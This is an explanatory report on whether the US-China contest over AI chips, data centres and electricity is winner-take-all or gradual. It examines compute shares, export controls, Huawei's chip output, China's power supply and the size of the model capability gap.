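# Whether competition over AI compute and power is winner-take-all or gradual

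## What is being contested, and what winning would mean

Companies and governments are competing for the computing power that artificial intelligence needs, and for the chips, buildings and electricity behind it. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the industry's growth, counts the sites now being built among the largest infrastructure projects in history in *What you need to know about AI data centers*. Many who favour the spending believe the contest is winner-take-all, meaning that whoever gets ahead stays ahead and coming second is worth little. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) quotes President Donald Trump's version: "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Others see the contest as gradual and AI as more like industrial strength, which a country can have more or less of. In their view, a country that falls behind can recover, and no single moment decides the outcome.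 The disagreement matters for policy because a permanent lead would justify haste and risks that an ordinary industrial advantage would not.

### Chips, data centres and electricity

Compute is the computing power available for training and running AI models. In training, a model learns patterns from a large body of data. Inference is running the finished model to do work, such as answering a question. Both consist of enormous numbers of small calculations. In *What you need to know about AI energy use*, Ostrovsky estimates that training a recent frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) takes about 10<sup>26</sup> calculations, and a single chatbot response about 10<sup>14</sup>. A training run therefore takes as much computation as a trillion responses, or a thousand responses for each of a billion people. ChatGPT alone had roughly a billion weekly users by June 2026, so inference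 also requires a lot of compute, and AI agents that work through long tasks use far more per request than a chatbot does. Companies also use many times as much compute on experiments, dead ends and models they never release as on the final training run. A company short of compute can try fewer ideas and serve fewer people with any good model it finds.

The calculations run on AI chips, most of them Nvidia's graphics processing units, or GPUs. Operators pack the chips into cabinets a little over two metres tall. One standard Nvidia rack holds 72 GPUs and draws more than 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as a rack in an ordinary data centre, which is why the newest sites need liquid cooling. What a site can compute depends on chips and electricity together:

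compute = performance of each chip × the smaller of (chips owned) and (electricity available ÷ electricity each chip needs)

Chips beyond what the electricity supply can run sit idle, and spare electricity does nothing for an owner who cannot get chips.

One gigawatt of power for computing hardware, somewhat more than the city of San Diego draws on average, runs about half a million of Nvidia's GB200-generation chips, at a capital cost of about $38 billion. Each building of OpenAI's campus in Texas holds about 50,000 GB200 chips on 103 megawatts, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* lists at least 440,000 chips of the same generation on 946 megawatts at the Memphis site of Elon Musk's SpaceXAI. Both ratios are a little under half a million chips per gigawatt, but the estimate is rough, since the data firm Cleanview counts roughly 550,000 chips at Colossus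 2. With cooling, the whole facility needs some 1.2 to 1.4 times the electricity of its hardware, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*. In November 2026 only one site in that ranking, the Anthropic-Amazon campus at New Carlisle, had passed a gigawatt of hardware.

The number of chips per gigawatt falls as chips grow larger. *Nvidia and Japan unveil world's first national AI infrastructure* (James, 2026) describes a planned site with 27,500 of Nvidia's newer Rubin GPUs on 140 megawatts, or about 200,000 per gigawatt. Analysts therefore convert chip counts into H100-equivalents, a unit that Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* defines as the peak performance of one Nvidia H100, an older chip. Measured this way, sites differ widely in how much computing they get from the same power. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that Huawei's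 site in Inner Mongolia gets 81,000 H100-equivalents from 170 megawatts. That is about 40% of what Colossus 2 gets per megawatt.

Very few firms make these chips. According to *Compute is a Strategic Resource*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), Nvidia has 80 to 95% of the market, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC fabricates about 90% of the most advanced logic chips, including both Nvidia's and Google's. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that TSMC needs to print the finest circuit patterns. High-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside the processor, is another choke point. In Epoch AI's analysis, it is for now the main limit on Huawei's output.

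A supply chain this narrow gives governments leverage through export controls, which are legal limits on selling AI chips and chipmaking equipment to certain countries. The United States restricted chipmaking equipment for China as early as 2019 and AI chips from 2022, and tightened the chip rules in each of the next three years, according to *Global Compute and National Security* (2025) from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. A single decision can shift a lot of compute. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that selling China three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026 would give it more compute than its own factories could supply until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest.

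Interconnection and permitting can also limit access to electricity. Interconnection is the process of getting the permission and equipment to connect a large electricity user or a power plant to the grid. Permitting is official approval for the buildings and for emissions from any generators on the site. Ostrovsky reports that a shortage of grid connections has pushed AI companies to generate their own electricity, typically from natural gas. According to Cleanview, Colossus 2 had no utility power in May 2026 and ran on gas turbines at a site with an estimated 59 of them. The turbines are just across the state line in Mississippi, and Epoch AI suggests that the company may have put them there to get faster approval.

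### Companies and states

People who speak of "the AI race" often mean two contests over AI compute at once. Companies compete for customers, revenue and the best model, while states compete for political power, meaning military and economic strength and a say in the rules that others follow.

A single data center can figure in both the contest between companies and the contest between countries. SpaceXAI owns the chips in Colossus 2, but one of the users is Anthropic, whose Claude models compete with SpaceXAI's Grok. The lease is ordinary commerce, but it would be hard to explain if the two companies believed that only one of them could survive. For the United States, it hardly matters which of them uses the chips.

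Companies and their government can also want opposite things. Axios' *Nvidia CEO says China on track "to win the AI race"* (2025) reports that Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has called the competition with China a "long-term, infinite race" and China a $50 billion opportunity for Nvidia. In July 2026 he defended the use of Chinese models against Trump officials and against OpenAI and Anthropic, both Nvidia customers. Those two companies accuse Chinese rivals of siphoning capabilities from their models and warn that America's lead is in danger, according to Axios' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang defends Chinese AI amid Kimi panic* (2026). Nvidia gains when more firms build and run AI, while OpenAI and Anthropic have to sell against cheap Chinese models. Because each position suits the business of whoever holds it, both are weak evidence of what the United States, as a state, stands to lose.

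Companies still have reason to use the language of competition between states. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces the habit to 2018, when Mark Zuckerberg appeared before the Senate over the Cambridge Analytica data scandal and argued that restricting American work on technologies like facial recognition would mean falling behind China.

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI at least as proficient as the most competent humans in every cognitive domain. The two contests would merge if AGI let its controller overpower everyone else, because that controller could be a company or a state. Otherwise, the most a company can win is a very large business subject to some government's laws.

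### Four meanings of "winning"

The White House titled its July 2025 AI Action Plan "Winning the Race". The plan likens AI to the space race, which had a definite goal in reaching the Moon. But it also promises economic and military benefits to whoever has "the largest AI ecosystem", which is a matter of size and has no set endpoint. Both passages appear in *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026), a critique by two law professors. "Winning the race" can refer to at least four different prizes, and evidence that a country is winning one of them may not be evidence about the others.

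The plainest sense of winning is crossing a finish line first. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that a race needs a defined goal state ("there is no GDP race"), and the only one they can find for AI is what the philosopher Nick Bostrom called a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for complete world domination. Companies often reach lesser milestones first, but that does not establish a lasting lead. OpenAI released o1, its first model built to reason at length before answering, in September 2024. The Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which performed about as well, a little over four months later.

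A lead widens by itself only if the advantage causes further advantage, as when a better model speeds up the research that produces the next one. Fast growth at the front is not enough. Epoch AI finds that the size of the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, but sites belonging to SpaceXAI, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta have held the record in turn. A single site is a rough proxy for a company's total compute, but this history does not look like one company pulling away.

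Some leads last without growing. Arbel and Tokson's examples are extreme ultraviolet lithography and stealth aircraft, where the leaders have stayed in front for decades because rivals lack the industrial capacity, capital and hands-on manufacturing knowledge. ASML's very stable lead in lithography gives leverage over who can make advanced chips, but it has not made the Netherlands a dominant power.

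Finally, a country can win by having a larger share of something that many countries have, as with steel. In early 2025 the United States had about 75% of the world's AI supercomputing capacity and China about 15%, according to an estimate that IAPS cites. Yet China was only months behind in reasoning models such as DeepSeek's R1, released that January, so the fivefold difference in capacity was a very poor guide to the gap in those models.

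Even "a lead in AI" may be too broad a phrase. *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think* distinguishes five contests between the United States and China, including the sprint to AGI, the use of AI in national security organisations and its use across the economy. It describes the United States as perhaps narrowly ahead in the sprint and in a more precarious position in the other four.

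### The winner-take-all argument and its denial

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum rebuild the usual case for racing from four assumptions: AGI is feasible soon, whoever alone controls it gains a decisive strategic advantage, a nation's security depends on who that is, and some other actor is racing or will. Mateusz, in a post for the research group Convergence Analysis, splits the case along similar lines and complains that people usually debate whether to race while leaving the other claims as unexamined background. Both reconstructions start from the advanced system. An argument for building data centres has to start further back, with the compute, and it takes four premises:

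1. One side can gain a lead in compute and hold it.
2. The compute lead yields a lasting lead in AI capability.
3. The capability lead widens by itself.
4. The leader can turn that lead into lasting power before rivals respond.

CNAS sets out most of the first three premises. It argues that the nation with the most compute can train the best systems, deploy them at scale and run the experiments that lead to new methods, and that these advantages are likely to produce a "self-reinforcing cycle" that makes the gap ever harder to close. CNAS also warns that the current American lead may be short-lived without better policy. Both claims can be true only if the cycle is not yet strong enough to protect the leader, so premise 3 is a forecast even for its supporters.

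The premises depend on each other. If a capability lead began to widen very quickly, the first two would need to hold only briefly, since a lead of some months might be enough to start the process. This fast version of the argument is the hardest for a sceptic to dismiss by pointing to how quickly rivals have caught up so far. Arbel and Tokson, who are sceptics, concede that self-improving AI is the one potential case for a durable lead, but they give reasons to expect diminishing returns.

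People who hold the gradual view reject at least one premise, but they differ over which. Arbel and Tokson mostly accept the first, since they think a sustainable lead may depend on chip design, lithography, data centres and electricity, but they reject the other three. Mateusz doubts the third and fourth. Kyle Chan told a House committee in written testimony in April 2026 that the United States would hold the decisive advantage "if everything boiled down to compute and the race to AGI", with the emphasis on "if". What the leader stands to win depends on which premises hold. Someone who accepts only premise 1 should expect the leader to have a larger share of the world's compute and little more. Someone who also accepts premise 2 should expect a steady lead in capability, which is valuable but which a rival can still hope to end.

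The argument holds only if all four premises are true. Suppose, for illustration, that each has a 70% chance of being true given the ones before it. The whole argument then has a chance of 0.7<sup>4</sup>, or about 24%. That is large enough to matter if the prize is control of the world's future, and a believer can reply that a one-in-four chance of permanent defeat is reason enough to hurry. This reply works only if hurrying is safe and requires giving up little, which is a separate question.

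Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum draw two priorities from the racing view, which are to avoid anything that slows one's own frontier development and to try to slow competitors' development. Most policies that people defend in the name of the race are versions of one of these priorities, but they do not all depend on the same premises.

| Conclusion | Premises needed | What else has to be true |
|---|---|---|
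| Being first is worth almost any cost | 1 to 4 | The leader can control what it builds, and a rival really is trying to get there first |
| Governments should drop AI safety rules because rules cost time | 1 to 4 | The rules cost more time than the lead can spare |
| Data centres should get faster permits so that the country keeps its lead | 1 and 2 | Permits are what holds up construction, and not chips |
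| The United States should keep its best chips from China | 1 and 2 | The controls work in practice, and China cannot soon replace the chips |
| Companies should build because customers will pay | None | Revenue covers the cost |

The second row is the one speakers most often shorten. With premises 1 and 2 alone, lost time is a real drawback, but a legislature can weigh it against whatever harm a rule prevents. Arbel and Tokson point out that governments already do this for prescription drugs, coal plants and cars. Premises 3 and 4 are needed to argue that lost time outweighs any harm the rule prevents.

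They also affect whether two rivals could agree to stop. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models a leading and a trailing state that must each choose between racing to superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, and pausing. In the model, the smaller the winner's advantage, which is the subject of premises 3 and 4, the less expected harm from losing control of the AI it takes to make a mutual pause stable and in both states' interest. Moderate uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence at all makes pausing rational in more cases, whereas confidence that it is possible encourages racing. The model's states are idealised, and real governments may misjudge how much winning is worth.

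## Chips against electricity: can a compute lead be held?

The United States has several times as much AI compute as China, but China generates more than twice as much electricity. Under Premise 1, one side can gain a lead in compute and keep it. Whether the United States can keep its lead depends largely on what each country runs short of first.

### Who has the compute

Nobody publishes an official count of AI chips by country, so every national figure is an estimate. The oldest method is to list known clusters of chips. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) did this from public reporting and estimated that it covered 10 to 20% of the world's capacity in March 2025. The familiar shares of 75% for the United States and 15% for China come from a list of this kind, which Epoch AI dates to May 2025. The method misses any site whose owner doesn't disclose it, so staff at the Federal Reserve (2026)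 read the Chinese figures as lower bounds.

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports an October 2026 estimate based on a newer method, which tracks chips across borders by combining customs records with domestic production. By this estimate, 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips China makes itself. The drop from 15% to 10% is not evidence that China's share declined, because the two methods count different things.

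Analysts can also count chips by owner, as Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) does for the large American cloud companies and for Chinese customers as a group. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* takes a Chinese share of about 11% from that database, but it measures the share in gigawatts, which overstates the computing power of a country whose chips do less work per watt. Chips that Chinese companies rent abroad don't count toward China's total in either customs or ownership records.

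Smuggling makes China's share of the world's AI chips more uncertain, but that share is small even at the top of the estimated smuggling range. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) implies that China had acquired about 1.2 million H100-equivalents legally or from its own factories by the end of 2025, and puts smuggled chips at a further 660,000. Together these make up 8 or 9% of a world stock of roughly 22 million. At the top of the smuggling range, 1.6 million, China's share would be about 13%.

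These totals go out of date quickly. The *AI Index Report 2026*, from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, gives a world total of 17.1 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia alone will ship about 23 million in 2026. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. At that rate, chips less than a year old make up about 60% of all the compute ever sold (1 − 1/2.5). A country that wants to keep a lead in compute therefore has to buy most of it again every year.

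### Huawei's output against Nvidia's

Huawei designs China's leading AI chips. In late 2025, the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) made a much-quoted estimate that Huawei's output of AI computing power would equal about 4% of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2% in 2027. CFR multiplied the number of chips each company would make by their total processing performance, a measure of raw arithmetic speed, using both companies' published product roadmaps. It gave Huawei deliberately generous production figures of two million chips in 2026 and four million in 2027, and assumed that Nvidia would make 6.75 million and then about 10 million. Huawei's percentage falls even though its production doubles, because Nvidia also makes more chips each year and replaces them with much faster ones. With CFR's median figures for Huawei, the percentage is under 3% in 2026 and 1% in 2027.

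Epoch AI published a newer estimate in September 2026 and arrived at almost the same place by another route. It worked out how many chips Huawei could equip with memory from each source it has:

| Memory source | Huawei chips in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Slower memory of a kind China already makes in volume | 750,000 |
| Foreign high-bandwidth memory, stockpiled or smuggled earlier | 430,000 |
| Chinese high-bandwidth memory | 240,000 |
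| Newly smuggled high-bandwidth memory | 80,000 |

The 1.5 million chips are equivalent to 880,000 H100s, just under 4% of Nvidia's 23 million. The share could be as high as 6% at the extremes of the estimate's uncertainty.

The two estimates also provide a small test of how well analysts judge Chinese production. CFR's generous case for 2025 was 800,000 Huawei chips, twice the highest public figure at the time, and Epoch AI now estimates that Huawei made that many. So the optimists about volume were right, but many of those chips used foreign parts that Huawei had stockpiled or smuggled, and Huawei's output was still less than 10% of Nvidia's.

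Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. If Huawei then has only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, its output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Huawei's total share falls as the foreign parts disappear, but the share it can sustain without them doubles between 2026 and 2028. On Chinese memory alone, its 2026 output would be about 1/200 of Nvidia's, because Nvidia has 73 times as much usable memory and gets 2.7 times as much computing out of each gigabyte (73 × 2.7 ≈ 200). In 2028, Nvidia would have 11 times as much memory and get 9 times as much computing out of each gigabyte, so Huawei's output would be about 1/100 of Nvidia's.

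Comparing Huawei with Nvidia leaves out other chip designers in both countries. In China, Cambricon, Alibaba and Baidu also design AI chips. In America, Broadcom shipped two million H100-equivalents of Google's TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, more than twice what Huawei will make in the whole year. The comparison also leaves out software, which currently favours Nvidia. DeepSeek tried to train a model on Huawei's chips but went back to Nvidia after Huawei's own engineers could not complete a run. Huawei does somewhat better when measured by memory bandwidth, which often limits inference. With only Chinese memory, it reaches 1.4% of Nvidia's output in 2026 and 3.2% in 2028.

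### China's electricity

OpenAI calls the American weakness in electricity the "electron gap". It warned that the United States could not keep its advantage in AI while the gap lasted, and urged the government to speed up the building of power plants, which would also benefit OpenAI. *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage* (Yew and Wen, 2026) reports that China generated 10.6 trillion kilowatt-hours in 2025, about a third of the world's electricity and 2.4 times the American figure. That year China added more than three times France's total generating capacity. France has roughly 150 gigawatts, so China added more than 450, over a third of the total American capacity of about 1,250 gigawatts. China plans to add another 1,500 gigawatts between 2026 and 2030.

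These capacity figures overstate what a data centre can use. A plant's nameplate capacity is the most it can produce at any moment in good conditions. A coal or nuclear plant can run close to that level for most of the year. A solar farm produces nothing at night, and a wind farm stops when the wind does. China wants two-thirds of the new capacity, or 1,000 gigawatts, to be renewable. Suppose that half is solar, averaging 15% of nameplate over a year, and half is wind, averaging 25%. The average output is then

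500 × 0.15 + 500 × 0.25 = 200 gigawatts

Even the average output of wind and solar farms is not all usable, because a data centre needs power on a calm night as well as at noon. Batteries, a backup plant or a long transmission line must fill the gaps.

China has been building all of these. *China Bets on Renewable Energy to Gain an AI Edge* (Liu, 2026) describes data centres that draw on wind, solar and batteries together. *China or US, who has the ticket to the finals* (Li, 2026), an article in the state-owned newspaper Global Times, says that 43 ultra-high-voltage lines carry electricity across the country from provinces with plenty of it. China also has underused coal plants, most of which run well under half the time, according to *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* by Rhodium Group, an American research firm. Rhodium estimates that China could power 280 gigawatts of data centres by 2030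 if they used American hardware. That is more than double the capacity it projects for the United States.

*The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment, cites an estimate that the American grid added only about 50 gigawatts of capacity between 2000 and 2023. That estimate is in "baseload-equivalent" gigawatts, which already allow for hours without enough wind or sun, so comparing it with China's nameplate figures would exaggerate the gap. It is fairer to compare electricity generated, and by that measure China's growth since 2005 has been more than 20 times America's.

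The evidence on building times is thinner. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a large data centre takes about 24 months from approval to running chips in the United States and 22 in the United Arab Emirates, but China is not among the ten countries they compare. Transmission lines take four to eight years in advanced economies, according to the International Energy Agency. In the Carnegie model, time also matters more than price. A one-year delay costs a 100-megawatt American site $543 million over its life, while a doubling of its electricity price costs $441 million. If China really can supply power soon, that is therefore a bigger advantage than its cheap power. CBS News' *While many Americans resist, China embraces AI data center boom* (2026) reports that Chinese AI firms face none of the opposition that slows American ones.

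In August 2026, companies including ByteDance's cloud business and the chip designer Cambricon signed deals for 13 projects, worth about $20 billion, in Ulanqab and Hohhot, neighbouring cities in windy Inner Mongolia. The sum is large for the region, but it would pay for only about half a gigawatt of Nvidia-based data centres, and some of it is for factories and chip testing rather than computing.

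The other is Sugon 8000 in the central city of Zhengzhou, which Li describes as the first entirely Chinese cluster of 100,000 AI processors. It fits in a hall of about 2,000 square metres because the processors sit in a cooling liquid. Li reports that it could meet 5 to 10% of China's demand for inference. Its total computing power also depends on how fast each processor is. If they matched the average Huawei chip of 2026, at about 0.6 of an H100, the cluster would equal about 60,000 H100s, or about 5% of SpaceXAI's computing power at Colossus 2.

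### When more electricity helps

Take as one unit the work that the best American chips do on one gigawatt, and suppose that China's own chips need three times the power for the same work. Then

usable compute = the smaller of (work the chips can do) and (gigawatts available ÷ 3)

An American rival has 10 gigawatts and enough chips to use them, so it has 10 units.

| Work China's chips can do | Electricity | Work the electricity can run | Usable compute | Gain from 3 more gigawatts |
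|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 units | 15 GW | 5 units | 5 units | 1 unit |
| 10 units | 30 GW | 10 units | 10 units | None |
| 2 units | 30 GW | 10 units | 2 units | None |
| 2 units | 60 GW | 20 units | 2 units | None |

If China has plenty of chips but only 15 gigawatts of electricity, every new power plant adds compute. At 30 gigawatts, it matches its rival's compute because the extra electricity fully makes up for its weaker chips. But if all its chips together can do only 2 units of work, 6 gigawatts are enough to run them. With a supply of 30 or 60 gigawatts, the remaining 24 or 54 are useless for AI.

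Actual Chinese figures are much closer to the bottom of the table than the top. Rhodium compares a Huawei system with Nvidia's GB200 racks and puts the power penalty at 2.5 rather than 3, which reduces its 280 gigawatts to the equivalent of about 110. That would still be enough to match American compute in 2030 if China had the chips. But all the chips Huawei makes in 2026 would need less than 2 gigawatts, or somewhat more with cooling, at the ratio of computing to power that Epoch AI estimates for Huawei's Horinger site. In Epoch AI's most optimistic scenario for 2030, a year of Huawei's output would need between 25 and 38 gigawatts. Phillips-Robins and colleagues conclude more generally that China has enough power and land for every chip it can plausibly make.

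Some American companies have the opposite problem, too little power for their chips. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, has said that power is his company's biggest issue. Such a firm gains nothing from more chips until it can plug them in. The electron gap therefore limits how fast the United States can extend its lead, but it does not let China catch up unless China can get chips. Elon Musk's prediction that Chinese computing power will "far exceed the rest of the world" rests partly on electricity, but China would also need chips for it to come true.

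### How export controls work, and how they leak

American chip controls require a licence to sell China any AI chip at least as capable as Nvidia's A100, a model from 2020. Other rules stop Chinese companies from having the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC make advanced AI chips for them. Since December 2024 the controls have also covered high-bandwidth memory. Chips still reach Chinese users by three routes, two of them legal.

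Smugglers typically buy through a company in a third country, which then sends the servers on. Prosecutors have charged employees of the server maker Supermicro with diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia hardware to one such company. To estimate total smuggling, Epoch AI counted the chips that indictments and journalists describe as diverted, nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, and adjusted for false allegations and undetected cases. It made a second estimate from the number of dealers in China and what they sell. Combining the two gave a median of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled through 2025, about a third of China's compute, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The range is wide mainly because authorities might catch anywhere from 10% to 80% of smuggling. As a rough check from trade statistics, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia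 recorded $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

Renting is simpler. A Chinese company can train its models on Nvidia chips in a Malaysian data centre, for example, without any chip entering China. This was generally legal until November 2026.

The last route is a licensed sale. In December 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would allow sales of Nvidia's H200, which has more than six times the processing power of the best chip China could previously buy. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, pressed his staff to approve such sales faster. Sales also depend on Beijing, which restricted imports of an earlier chip, the H20, after Washington lifted a ban on it in July 2025. CFR thinks the restrictions were almost certainly a negotiating tactic.

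On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department moved to restrict Chinese firms' renting of American AI chips. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, describes an interim final rule, which an agency can put into force before it has dealt with public comments. The rule restricts exports to data centres that supply "significant volumes" of computing to companies from countries under an American arms embargo, including China, according to ChinaTechNews' *US Tightens Advanced AI Chip Export Restrictions On China* (2026). Political Wire's *Commerce Moves to Crack Down On Chip Exports* (2026) quotes a Wall Street Journal report that exporters will need licences for Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia, Singapore and Brazil. EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026) reports the department as saying that the rule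 took effect on 19 November, but Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026) says it takes effect after 90 days.

The law has become stricter about chips in other countries while allowing licensed sales of fairly powerful ones to China itself. The Commerce Department decides on both, and the administration is divided over how to regulate overseas sales. Congress is considering going further by adding the MATCH Act to the annual defence bill. The act would press the Netherlands and Japan to stop servicing controlled chipmaking machines already in Chinese factories. Rhodium expects the machines to degrade and eventually fail without that servicing.

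### No country holds the whole chain

The MATCH Act would need Dutch and Japanese companies to act because the United States does not make all the machines. Rhodium tries to measure such dependence across eight layers of technology. It turns the market shares of individual products into scores from 0 to 4 and averages the scores for each layer. It compares China with a "G7+" group made up of the G7, the rest of the European Union, South Korea, Taiwan, Norway, Australia, Mexico and Israel.

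| Layer | Rhodium's verdict | An example |
|---|---|---|
| Critical raw materials | China dominant | China is the top refiner of 19 of 20 strategic materials |
| Energy | China leads | Coal plants with capacity to spare |
| Semiconductors | G7+ dominant | TSMC has over 11 times the advanced capacity of Huawei and its manufacturer SMIC |
| Cloud infrastructure | G7+ dominant | American firms outspent Chinese ones ten to one in 2025 |
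| AI models | Parity | American models perform better, Chinese open models get more downloads |
| Connectivity | G7+ slight edge | China matches the group in sales of mobile network equipment |
| Connected devices | China dominant | China made 47% of smartphone exports in 2023 |
| Applications and services | G7+ dominant | No Chinese vendor of online business software earns $1 billion a year |

The group is far ahead in semiconductors and cloud infrastructure, the layers that matter most directly for compute. But average market shares can miss a small product that everything else needs, such as germanium. The germanium market is tiny, and China produces about 79% of the world's supply. Germanium is used in fibre-optic cable, and a rack of AI chips can need dozens of times as much cable as an ordinary server rack. China restricted germanium exports in 2023, soon after the American chip controls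 began. China also depends on the group, and Epoch AI estimates that it is 2.7 times as exposed to semiconductor supply shocks as the United States. Both countries depend on Taiwan for chips.

Phillips-Robins and colleagues conclude that the United States should lead a "compute coalition" of democracies. It would be a loose network, without a treaty organisation, whose members would approve each other's data centre projects faster, invest together in critical minerals and share safety research. The plan addresses the American electricity shortage because the United States, its allies and India together generate nearly three times as much electricity as the United States alone. They prefer this to relying on the Gulf monarchies, which build fast but are within reach of Iranian missiles. Iran struck two Amazon data centres in the Emirates in March 2026.

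The proposal's weak point is speed, which has the most value in its own model. New data centres can wait up to seven years for a grid connection in Germany and up to ten in the Netherlands. Europe's major reported AI data centres together appear to have less computing power than the single Anthropic-Amazon campus at New Carlisle. The lead would also belong to a coalition rather than to the United States alone. Washington could not count on directing compute located in a dozen countries with their own interests, and Rhodium warns against assuming that partners will give up sovereignty for access to American technology.

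### Widening or temporary

The argument that the American lead is widening begins with chip performance. CFR calculated in late 2025 that the best American chip was about five times as powerful as Huawei's best and would be 17 times as powerful by the second half of 2027. Epoch AI's newer figures are 7 times now and about 17.5 times next year. The gap is hard to close quickly. Without the most advanced lithography machines, SMIC can fit only about half as many transistors in a given area as TSMC, and Epoch AI expects that to remain so through 2030. Huawei plans to compensate by stacking layers of circuits, but its first AI chip of this kind is due in 2030, two years after Nvidia's. Huawei also cannot make up the difference by producing more chips. CFR estimates that even if Huawei made a hundred times as many by 2027, it would still produce less than half as much computing power as Nvidia.

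Those who think the lead is temporary are mostly talking about later years. One contributor to *Serving LLM on Huawei CloudMatrix*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, accepts that China will be well behind in 2027 but sees a "very serious chance" that it overtakes the United States after 2030. By then China may have its own extreme ultraviolet machines, and American companies may face worse power shortages. Some trends support this view. Rhodium reports that sales by China's five leading makers of chipmaking equipment have recently grown 36% a year, while the Chinese sales of the five leading foreign firms have slipped. China's biggest memory maker, CXMT, could raise its monthly production of high-bandwidth memory from 5,000 wafers at the end of 2025 to 100,000 in 2028. Software may also improve. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the tools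 for Chinese chips as bug-prone and poorly documented, but export controls push more Chinese developers to use them, and the developers' complaints help Huawei fix the faults.

Both cases can be right, since they concern different periods. The forecasts for this decade are based on published roadmaps and factories that can be counted, and they agree closely. Even in Epoch AI's optimistic scenario for Chinese memory, Huawei's output in 2030 is only about a seventh of Nvidia's in 2028. The forecasts for the 2030s depend on whether China masters extreme ultraviolet lithography, which can't be predicted from roadmaps.

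American policy is a nearer threat to the lead. Before export controls, China accounted for 20 to 25% of Nvidia's revenue. Suppose China has 10% of the world's compute and Washington lets it buy 20% of one year's new chips. New chips make up about 60% of the stock, so China's share would rise to about 16% within the year (0.6 × 20% + 0.4 × 10%). If it could buy only 3% of the new chips, its share would fall to about 6%. China has the electricity to run the chips in either case. The United States and its partners can probably hold their lead in compute until about 2030 if successive governments keep choosing to do so.

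## Does more compute buy a lasting lead in capability?

The United States has had five to ten times as much AI compute as China in recent years, yet its best models have led by only months. This is consistent with premise 2, because a seven-month lead that never closes is still a lasting lead. But a tenfold advantage in compute should produce a lead of more than seven months, and whether the lead can grow depends on what has kept it this small.

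### Measuring the gap

A capability gap of seven months means the follower's best model has just matched what the leader's best model could do seven months ago. Measuring this gap requires a common scale, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which Epoch AI builds by combining dozens of benchmarks, or standard sets of test problems. OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150 on the ECI. Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024.

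The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) borrows a method from school testing. It treats models as students and benchmark tasks as exam questions, and uses the pattern of right and wrong answers to estimate a capability θ for each model and a difficulty δ for each task. The chance that a model solves a task is then

p = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−(θ − δ)</sup>)

In April 2026, CAISI (2026) evaluated DeepSeek's V4 Pro, the strongest Chinese model it had tested, and found it about level with GPT-5, which was then eight months old. CAISI measured capability on a scale where a model solves a task half the time if its capability equals the task's difficulty. By this measure, GPT-5.5, OpenAI's newest model at the time, had about twelve times V4 Pro's odds of solving a given task.

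Other evaluators compare closed models with open-weight ones, whose parameters anyone can download. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) does this for hacking skills. *How far behind are open models*, a LessWrong post, covers 17 benchmarks and measures the time between a closed model first passing a given score and an open-weight model doing so. Since mid-2024, the results are almost the same if only Chinese open models are counted, so these comparisons also give some indication of the gap between the US and China.

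| Measured by | Comparison | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Chinese and American models, 2023 to 2025 | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro and American models, April 2026 | 8 months |
| Epoch AI | Open-weight and closed models, early 2026 | 4 months |
| UK AISI | Open-weight and closed models on hacking, July 2026 | 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 in 2025 |
| *How far behind are open models* | Open-weight and closed models, public benchmarks | 4 to 6 months |
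| *How far behind are open models* | Open-weight and closed models, private benchmarks | 8 to 10 months |

Part of the disagreement comes from converting scores into months. Epoch AI's four-month gap is also a gap of 8 index points, which would take nearly seven months to close at 14 points a year. Scores jump when new models are released, so a follower's score usually falls between the scores of two of the leader's models. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 points out that the estimated gap is too long or too short depending on which of the two models the analyst picks, and prefers to fit smooth curves to both sides' scores.

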